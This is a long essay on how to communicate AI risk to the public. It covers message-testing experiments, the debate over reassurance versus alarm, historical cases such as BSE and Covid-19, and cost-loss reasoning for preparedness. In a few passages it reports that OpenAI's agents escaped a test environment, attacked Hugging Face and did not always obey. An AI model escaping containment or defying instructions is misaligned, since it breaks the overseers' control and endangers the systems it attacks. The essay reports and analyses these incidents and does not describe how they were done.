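Many people who worked on immediate harms agreed with the editors. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that money and lawmakers' attention could shift to hypothetical dangers. A month later Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made much the same argument as the industry's critics when he said that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems.

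Few people who argued that talk of extinction distracts from AI's everyday harms explained how this would happen. According to an essay in the magazine *Noema*, people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so if famous scientists talk about extinction, journalists and legislators will follow. But it is unclear whether extinction would take attention from biased hiring software or from unrelated subjects such as football and tax policy. Someone who starts reading about AI because of extinction may also read about hiring software.

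Some of the public had a similar objection in 2023. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 26 per cent disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of these, 36 per cent, or roughly 9 per cent of the public, said other priorities were more important, often climate change.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to *Nature* with a rule from risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is why it makes sense to take shelter even if most tornado warnings are false. Price took a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species from commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, about one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. Experts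 give a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, which is 200,000 times as high. Anyone who dismisses the danger therefore has to be extremely sure, and Price thought *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise for that.

A familiar objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepted the point but replied that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

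This is a good argument for taking existential risk seriously, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, since a serious risk can still draw attention away from other problems. Price replied that AI regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, so concentrating on one would be foolish. Researchers can test whether people can worry about both.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not quietly change them to suit the results.

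Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, all five were about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they were asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up several things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

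The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69, so without the correction about three would appear significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating (scale) | February | May | June |
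|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

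If headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last four rows should be negative, but only one is. After reading about extinction, participants in May thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though this result narrowly missed significance after the correction (0.051, where the threshold is 0.05). The June experiment found no such drop, and it should have been more precise because it had more participants and each rated every statement. However, half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June experiment could have missed a real effect among British readers.

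Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential risks, whichever headlines they had seen. But they rated the impact of the two about the same, even though existential risks include human extinction. The rating scale may partly explain this, because someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

### Attention, money and law

The experiments measured what people thought after seeing a few headlines once, so they can't show what happens after months of coverage. They also can't show much about funding or law, because people can rate any number of problems as serious, while foundations and Senate committees have limited money and time and have to choose between them.

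The events of 2023 offer little evidence that talk of extinction distracted institutions from AI's everyday harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement on extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. The best counterexample is the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, where three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness.

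These cases can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction, and campaigners against bias might have received even more money. But existential risk appeared in only about 7 per cent of news articles on AI's harms up to late 2024, so it can't have taken much space from other harms. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. He thinks campaigns about the two kinds of risk have often helped each other, although the campaigners have generally been unwilling to work together.

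Talk about jobs and children could also distract people from the risk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, but their article concentrates on whether talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Campaigners who lead with everyday harms need to know whether doing so makes people think less about extinction.

### Eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which subjects would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

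The survey used best-worst scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where some people give everything a 9. It also produces a lot of data. With 1,063 respondents, each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If people chose at random, each message would be picked as best and as worst about 885 times each, so its score would be about zero. A message that appeared 3,540 times and was picked as best 1,300 times and as worst 500 times would score 800 divided by 3,540, or about 0.23.

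The theme of jobs ranked first on average, followed by children, with existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. The three messages about children did about equally well, so that theme seems to depend least on wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

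The scores are relative, so some messages had to rank last even if all 18 would have led people to make a phone call. Existential risk could be a weaker theme than jobs and still motivate many people. Trippenbach and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that existential risk fails to engage the public.

The number of showings also makes the comparison between themes look more certain than it is. About 3,540 showings are enough to measure a single message precisely, but each theme had only three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which a user said AI had been a good therapist until it made him doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero. Extinction might also have scored better with three differently written messages.

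Trippenbach and colleagues campaign for AI regulation and had already argued on psychological grounds that warnings of extinction put people off. But they take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. A greater weakness is that respondents only reported what they thought would make them act. A campaigner could measure the actual effect by sending different messages to randomly chosen groups and counting the phone calls that result.

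Some evidence suggests that people respond to a fuller explanation. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants more public education about AI safety, people spent three minutes reading about superintelligence. The text was based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's story of a child who inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest candidates from schemers. Afterwards, 52 per cent were at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent were at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson tested only this one text, so an equally good one about jobs might have had a larger effect.

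### Whether the ranking still holds

Other studies suggest that how people rank these themes depends on what they are asked to decide. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey that asked almost 6,200 Americans when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Seventy per cent supported them if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 per cent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 per cent if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was lower for a major error in a legal case (58 per cent) and for wrong answers to a student (43 per cent).

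Loss of control did as well as harm to a child and much better than some everyday harms. A power cut is much smaller than extinction, but it is easy to picture. When messages about loss of control do badly, it may therefore be because they are vague. If so, campaigners could improve them without changing the subject.

Messages about jobs did well when the outcome measured was support for a party. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) compared more than 1,000 political videos from January 2025 to March 2026, and found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The report's example of such a video claimed that AI would eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, and promised a guaranteed new job, health care and protection against losing one's home. This is an alarming message about transformative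 AI, but the increase in support may have come more from the offer of free health care than from any policy on AI.

In Blue Rose's March survey, 79 per cent of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and 56 per cent that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. Fewer people were concerned about the more personal risk, though the one-year limit may explain part of the gap. Campaigners who take the advice to "make it personal" too literally could miss the more widespread concern.

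All of this evidence predates the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody seems to have repeated the 18-message test since. The closest newer study is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences they like. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and again in August.

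In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script instead described how OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment and attacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that a danger they had thought was speculative now seemed real to them.

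Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face incident, explaining what could go wrong in future, and proposing rules. It didn't test the opposite order, so the order may not matter. The August script had changed in other ways too. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The published summary gives neither scores nor the number of participants. But the result makes sense, because the incident gave people the example that commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum had said was missing in 2022.

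Polls from September also show widespread fear of the larger dangers, although they didn't test messages. In a CBS News poll, most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but a larger share worried about people using it to harm others. Quinnipiac University found the same order, with 73 per cent concerned about a threat to human survival. In a Politico poll reported by The Blaze, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Messages about criminals, terrorists or hostile governments using AI might therefore do better than messages about AI acting alone.

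Concern about extinction has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about it rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Campaigners who lead with extinction may now reach liberals more easily than conservatives. Large majorities of both Trump and Harris voters support holding companies liable for harm to children, so campaigners can still reach both groups with that subject.

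### Leading with everyday harms

The main argument for leading with everyday harms is that people will support rules for AI without first accepting a forecast about superintelligence. In Engagious's first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious now recommends policies including government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, a switch to turn AI off in a crisis and stricter controls on chip exports. All four could reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Groups that advise candidates, such as the Center for Humane Technology in *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, already stress job loss, energy bills and children's prospects.

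The main argument against it is that people tend to get the rule they asked for. Catalytic converters cleaned up the air in cities without reducing the carbon dioxide that cars emit. In the same way, a county that refuses a data centre may protect its water while the company builds the same facility elsewhere and trains the same model in it. The following examples show how one complaint can lead to two kinds of rule:

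| Everyday harm | Rule that deals only with this harm | Rule that could also help against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself | Age limits for chatbots | Outside testing of models before release |
| Criminals use AI to empty bank accounts | Refunds for customers | A duty to report serious AI incidents |
| A company replaces its call centre with AI | Retraining for the staff | Public reports on how much work AI does unsupervised |
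| A data centre raises electricity bills | A local building ban | A national register of the largest data centres |

Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the same institutions can serve both purposes. Public anger over suicides could lead to safety tests, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, and a government could later use these against larger dangers. They compare this to how air quality, wildlife and energy became one political subject, "the environment". But they admit that a campaign could get no further than parental controls, which would calm the public without giving the government any new ability to deal with catastrophes.

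Environmental history partly supports them. The US Environmental Protection Agency was created in 1970 amid anger about smog and dirty rivers, and it began regulating carbon dioxide from cars forty years later. An institution created to address one kind of harm did take on another, but a similar delay would be far too long if AI becomes transformative within twenty years.

Some powers also transfer better than others. An inspector with the right to examine a model can look for bad advice to teenagers this year and for signs of deception next year, if the agency hires people who know how. Liability transfers less well, because no court can collect more than a company owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. The threat of a lawsuit may still make a company careful about a death that could cost it $50 million.

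Campaigners can reduce this problem by covering the larger danger in the first bill. In Toscano and Stone's survey, penalties for a rogue AI were about as popular as penalties for a teenager's suicide, so a liability law that covered both should not lose much support.

Leading with everyday harms can also seem manipulative. Engagious openly describes using people's present worries to gain credibility and then introducing catastrophic risks. A mother who signs a petition about chatbots may feel used when she learns that the organisers mainly fear extinction, and opponents of regulation have a reason to tell her. Nobody seems to have tested how people react when they find this out.

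A speaker can honestly start with a risk the listener already cares about, as long as they don't hide a larger worry or exaggerate the smaller one. A campaigner could say, "I want inspectors to check that chatbots are safe for children. I also think AI could one day escape our control, and I want the same inspectors to check for that."

Vague wording can mislead people even when the campaigner hides nothing. In spring 2026 a volunteer for Alex Bores's campaign in New York found that voters readily talked about losing control of AI. Some readers of the volunteer's account doubted that the voters meant a machine takeover. They thought the voters more likely meant that companies, employers and governments would control AI and ordinary people would not.

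## Reassuring messages and what they do

Reassuring messages about AI range from corrections of false claims to silence about real dangers, and they can have very different effects. People rarely panic in disasters, so fear of panic is a poor reason for officials to withhold bad news. British ministers who played down mad cow disease lost the public's trust when people began to die of it. Fear has done harm too, most clearly after nuclear accidents. In experiments, speakers who admitted that a number was uncertain lost little trust. Almost all of this evidence comes from disease, disasters and nuclear power, and nobody seems to have tested whether reassurance about AI leaves people better or worse prepared.

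### The case for calm

People who want calmer messages about AI usually say that others overstate the danger, or that AI will change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They also argue that fear makes people panic and governments pass bad laws, and that calm people have the patience to retrain, test systems and write rules that work. Someone can accept this argument about fear and still think the danger is great.

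Several reassuring accounts appeared after Anthropic employees warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, called extinction from AI "a made-up risk" that people know from science fiction, and compared it to aliens landing tomorrow. The experts' median forecasts, by contrast, give an AI catastrophe a small but real chance even if progress is slow, though such a catastrophe would not necessarily mean extinction.

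Others who offer reassurance still want limits on AI. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, told Warrier (2026), in *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*, that describing only scary outcomes was "fear-mongering", which he thought the West used to keep others away from AI. But he also wanted investors to stop funding superintelligence, which he compared to human cloning, something scientists have chosen not to pursue. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), by two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental doom, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than either side supposes. The two critics did not think the AI that attacked Hugging Face had a will of its own, but they still found the attack worrying because software can do terrible damage without one.

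The claim that calm people adapt better has little direct support. In a British survey of 324 people early in the Covid-19 pandemic, those who feared the virus more reported changing their behaviour more, for example by washing their hands and keeping their distance. The survey can't show that fear caused the change, but it gives no reason to think that fear prevented it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

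The best-known reassuring account is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Their main argument is that AI will change society slowly, because new methods have to be turned into products, and organisations then have to adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. A model that reads scans better than any doctor, for example, still needs regulatory approval, room in hospital budgets and staff who have learned when to overrule it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to take decades. They call this the median outcome but give no probabilities.

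"AI as Normal Technology" does not deny that AI will be transformative. It also counts electricity and the internet as "normal", so it is reassuring about how fast AI will change society and who will control it, but not about how much will change.

The title "AI as Normal Technology" suggests something milder than Narayanan and Kapoor mean. They opened *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) by explaining that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and Narayanan had to repeat the point in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. Mounk replied that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal". A legal scholar writing for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal research, praised the phrase as worthy of a bumper sticker but predicted that people would misinterpret it. The title of *AI 2027* caused similar confusion.

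A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it has no bearing on whether they are right.

Their message became more urgent during 2026. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" something broke the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. He doubted that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work, but expected future jobs to be radically different.

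By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling for "dramatic institutional change". They expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, although expert reviewers had rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. They still thought human institutions would slow the effects, which should reassure readers only if they use the extra time.

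### Fear and bad law

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against alarm mostly because of the laws it might produce. In their 2025 essay, they warn that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The journalist Derek Thompson called the essay one of the wisest he had read about AI, then asked what would happen if it was wrong. He thought dangers such as cyberattacks justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies could release.

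Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, answers him. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military force, even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that tried to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license models and control what researchers publish, and might delay the spread by only those few months.

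They would rather spend money on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They also acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because a criminal can attack a hospital without having to reorganise it first. Their reassuring argument about jobs therefore doesn't apply to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Price points out that emergency room doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He wants society to treat AI like a possible heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a ban on releasing a model more like a conviction, which needs strong evidence. Both rules make sense where they are normally used, and which one suits AI depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and how much harm a mistaken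 restriction would do.

### Corrections, assurances and silence

A council can calm people about lead pipes by showing that a rumour of poisoned children is false, by announcing that it is replacing the pipes, or by withholding the test results. All three may reduce a parent's immediate fear, but they differ in how well they prepare her for any real danger.

A 2025 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, were the work of AI. Gopal writes in *Taming 'unsupervised children'* that the claim did not hold up under scrutiny. Correcting such a claim helps people prepare, because a hospital that believed the figure might neglect its passwords and backups to buy protection against AI. But the correction shows only that the figure was wrong, and AI agents did break into Hugging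 Face the following year.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, offered a different reassurance. Gopal reports that he called the agents "talented but unsupervised children" who had done no real harm, and said long-established security principles could contain them. He treats the danger as real but manageable, so the value of his reassurance depends on whether people apply those principles. Gopal objects that METR found the agents did not always obey, which makes them harder to control.

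The Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a September 2026 column, gives a fuller version of "it is being handled". The columnist wrote that since April the leading companies had been holding back models they considered too dangerous, and that since June the US government had been reviewing planned releases. Outsiders can at least partly check both claims. He added that OpenAI's Astra model had been in public use for three weeks without trouble, but this is weak evidence of safety. A model that caused one serious incident a year on average would still have about a 94 per cent chance of causing none in any given three weeks.

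Assurances work better when binding measures back them. In September 2007 the British financial regulator told Northern Rock's customers that the bank was solvent, but they went on queuing to take out their savings. The queues disappeared after the government guaranteed the deposits. For AI, a comparable measure might be to give an inspector legal power to stop a release. Gopal points out that when companies admit outside evaluators voluntarily, they can also change the terms.

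Suppose a company discovers that its model can break into software that most hospitals use. Keeping the method secret until the hospitals have repaired their systems protects patients, but telling the hospitals that nothing serious has happened puts patients at risk, because a busy manager will put off the repair. Officials can therefore have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, but those reasons don't justify hiding the danger from people who could reduce it.

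### Do frightened people panic?

The American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli studied disasters for half a century and found that panic, the usual reason given for silence, was rare. Panic, in the sense of wild flight without regard for others, was most likely when people thought they were about to be trapped, felt powerless and believed nobody would help them. More often, people looked for their relatives, helped strangers and left in reasonable order, as most survivors of the World Trade Center did in 2001.

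Officials who expect disorder can cause harm. Kathleen Tierney, Christine Bevc and Erica Kuligowski studied the response to Hurricane Katrina, which hit New Orleans in August 2005. News reports exaggerated the looting and violence. Two days after the storm, with people still stranded in flooded houses, the mayor ordered police to switch from search and rescue to dealing with looters. In 2008 Lee Clarke and Caron Chess wrote about "elite panic", in which people in power may fear that the public will panic, cause it to panic, or panic themselves. Panic among leaders is especially dangerous because they command more people than ordinary residents do.

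This research applies only partly to AI. Fires and storms are over quickly, and people can see both the danger and their neighbours. A gradual loss of jobs would not require anyone to flee. The researchers also used a narrow definition of panic, which leaves out bank runs. It is sensible for a customer to withdraw her savings when everyone else is doing so, but together these withdrawals can bring down a sound bank.

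Something similar could happen with careers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Thompson noted in 2026 that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. If students had taken this advice, hospitals would now be short of radiologists, even though nobody had panicked in Quarantelli's sense.

His conditions do suggest which messages about AI to avoid. "It is coming, you can't stop it and nobody is in charge" describes people as trapped, powerless and alone. People in that position in a burning building need to know where the exits are, and telling them there is no fire won't help.

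### British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British herds in the 1980s because farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. In 1989 a committee of experts judged it most unlikely to affect humans, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance much more often than the caveat. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans.

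Lord Phillips led the official BSE Inquiry. Its *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) cleared the government of lying, since it had sincerely believed the risk was remote. But the government had been preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction", and Phillips judged its campaign of reassurance a mistake. The public felt betrayed in 1996 and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. By the time of the report, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying of the human form of the disease.

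Reassurance also weakened the precautions. The government had banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food in 1989, but it didn't tell the people who enforced such measures that human lives might depend on them. In 1995 inspectors found spinal cord still attached to carcasses in some slaughterhouses. AI companies could make the same mistake by persuading their own staff that loss of control is only a theoretical worry. An engineer who believes this has little reason to read a dull monitoring log carefully.

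The disease killed 178 people in Britain, though some scientists had feared it might kill hundreds of thousands. The officials' belief that the risk was small was closer to the truth than the worst forecasts, but they should have said that they might be wrong. The Independent reported that Phillips's team advised expert committees not to "water down" their assessments for fear of alarming the public.

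### Covid-19

In February 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward privately that the new coronavirus was deadlier than even severe flu, while assuring the public that it was under control. In March he told Woodward that he liked to play it down because he didn't want to create a panic. In Britain, Boris Johnson told reporters on 3 March that he had shaken hands with everybody at a hospital with coronavirus patients. The same day, his government's behavioural advisers agreed that it should advise people against shaking hands.

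The UK Covid-19 Inquiry focused more on slow decisions than on public statements, but it found reassurance inside the government too. Its *Module 2 Report* concludes that all four governments in the United Kingdom relied partly on "misleading assurances" that the country was ready for a pandemic, and it calls February 2020 "a lost month". The inquiry estimated that locking down on 16 March, a week earlier than Britain did, would have reduced deaths in the first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes*, published by Garden Court North, whose barristers represent bereaved families. The estimate comes from a model, so it is uncertain.

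The inquiry added in its press release, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. Early complacency thus led to more drastic measures later. Narayanan and Kapoor predict the same pattern with AI if governments don't invest in resilience now, because they will then resort to harsher and less effective controls.

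The clearest evidence that reassuring messages change behaviour comes from American television. In February 2020 two popular Fox News hosts with broadly similar audiences treated the coronavirus differently. Tucker Carlson warned that it was serious, while Sean Hannity played it down until March. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that Hannity's viewers took precautions such as cancelling travel later than Carlson's did. Places where Hannity was unusually popular compared with Carlson had about a third more cases in mid-March and over 20 per cent more deaths at the end of the month. To rule out other differences between the audiences, the researchers used local variation in how many people tend to have the television on when each programme airs. If they are right, a few weeks of reassurance led to more deaths.

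### When fear did the harm

After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, pregnant women across Europe worried that radiation had damaged their babies. In Greece, some obstetricians were as frightened as their patients. A study in the British Medical Journal estimated that this fear led to about 2,500 abortions of otherwise wanted pregnancies there, or 23 per cent of early pregnancies at the time. The dose people in Greece received was at most one millisievert, which is less than most people get from natural sources in a year and far too low to justify an abortion.

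The 2011 Fukushima accident shows that both fear and reassurance can cause harm. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and the prefecture attributes over 2,300 deaths, mostly of older people, to evacuation and displacement. In 2021 the UN's scientific committee on radiation reported no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. Some of the evacuation was prudent, and staying might have been worse for people close to the plant. But Japan also shut down its other reactors, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that more than a thousand people died over the next few years because the higher prices led them to heat their homes less.

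Before the accident, however, the industry and its regulators had assured the public that a severe accident could not happen, and preparing seriously for one would have contradicted that message. When one did happen, hospitals had no workable plans for moving their patients, and dozens died during or soon after evacuation. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. Fear may have kept people away from their homes for too long, but years of reassurance had left the country unprepared to evacuate them safely.

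### Saying what is uncertain

Specialists in risk communication, such as the American consultant Peter Sandman, recommend a message between alarm and comfort, in which the speaker admits what she doesn't know, says what she is doing about it, and gives people something to do. After an AI incident, a company might write: "Our agents escaped from a test last night. We don't yet know whether they copied customers' data. We have switched them off and will publish what we find on Friday. If you have an account with us, please change your password today."

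Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it lowers trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as the unemployment rate, either alone or with some sign that it was uncertain. Giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. An official who says "between 2 and 10 per cent, depending on how fast AI improves" should therefore lose less trust than one who says "experts aren't sure".

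Honest messages can still discourage people. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different messages about a Covid-19 vaccine. Frank information about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered trust. Officials who speak as frankly about AI may make people less willing to use it.

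In experiments with over 6,000 Americans, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down the uncertainty in Covid-19 forecasts could raise support in the short term, but that later reversals could erode trust.

Uncertainty about transformative AI is harder to convey than a range around an unemployment rate, because it consists largely of experts disagreeing. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed earlier experiments and found that disagreement among experts tended to have worse effects on audiences than ranges and error margins did. Honest statements about AI will probably reduce trust more than the statements in van der Bles's study did.

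The philosopher Dan Williams offers reassurance while acknowledging uncertainty. In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, he expects a revolution at least as large as the industrial one, in much less time, and stresses the "enormous uncertainty" about how it will unfold. If he is wrong about the danger, his listeners will have less reason to feel betrayed than people who heard Kaplan call the danger made up.

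The rest of Sandman's advice is harder to follow. A customer can change her password after a data breach, but she can do nothing so simple about a superintelligence that might exist in 2040. Officials can tell her which tests companies must pass and who can stop a release. If there are no such tests and nobody can stop a release, calm wording won't reassure her.

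## From public attention to preparedness

Public attention protects people from transformative AI only if somebody prepares because of it. Attention led to new rules in the United States in 2026, but most of them concern data centres. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California, New York and Illinois had already adopted the laws that deal most directly with loss of control. Two leading AI companies backed the Illinois law. Older cases show that attention can fail to lead to protection, and that experts and companies sometimes prepare without much public pressure.

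### Who can prepare

Individuals can prepare mainly for immediate harms. A bookkeeper who thinks AI may take over her work can save six months' living expenses. She can also agree on a secret word with her parents, so that a scammer using a copy of her voice can't trick them.

Employers and schools can make sure that essential work continues. A hospital can practise running on paper for a week in case an AI agent disables its computers. A school can test pupils orally, so that teachers still know what pupils have learned when software writes the essays.

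Governments can make AI companies report accidents, give an official the power to stop a dangerous system, and help people who lose their jobs. In July 2026, for example, Senator Mark Warner proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund. It would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

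Most of the protection has to come from governments and large organisations. If only the bookkeeper's own firm replaces her, her savings will probably last until she finds another job, since other firms will still be hiring. If they all buy the same software within a year, thousands of bookkeepers will be looking for work when her savings run out. A government can tax the companies that gain from the software and support her for longer. She also can't inspect a model in a company's data centre or switch it off. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told pollsters about *The Terminator*, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", as Boston 25 News reported. He was right that he can't control it alone, but he can vote, join a union or write to his senator.

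### When preparing is worth the cost

Meteorologists call the reasoning behind sheltering from tornadoes the cost-loss rule. It applies to any danger, and says that preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. Suppose the hospital's paper drill costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50 if an attack comes. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2 per cent. If the chance of an attack is 3 per cent, the hospital should hold the drill, because it spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 1.5.

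If the drill works only half the time, it prevents a loss of 25 on average, so the threshold rises to 1/25, or 4 per cent.

A false alarm may also make people trust the next warning less. Suppose the hospital will face a real attack some years later, and a false alarm now makes staff 2 percentage points more likely to ignore the warning about it. Ignoring that warning would lose the hospital 50, so the false alarm adds an expected loss of 1. The hospital loses 1 by running the drill whether or not an attack comes, and another 1 in expectation if no attack comes this time. If *p* is the probability of an attack this time, the drill is worthwhile when 50*p* is greater than 1 + (1 − *p*), so when *p* is above 2/51, or about 3.9 per cent.

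| The drill costs 1 and an attack costs 50 | Prepare if the probability is above |
|---|---:|
| The drill always works | 2.0% |
| The drill works half the time | 4.0% |
| The drill always works, but a false alarm costs 1 in lost trust | 3.9% |
| The drill works half the time, and a false alarm costs 1 in lost trust | 7.7% |

If the costs in the table applied to an AI catastrophe, someone who accepted the experts' forecast of 10 per cent for fast progress should prepare in all four cases. The experts' forecast of 2 per cent for slow progress would only just reach the lowest threshold.

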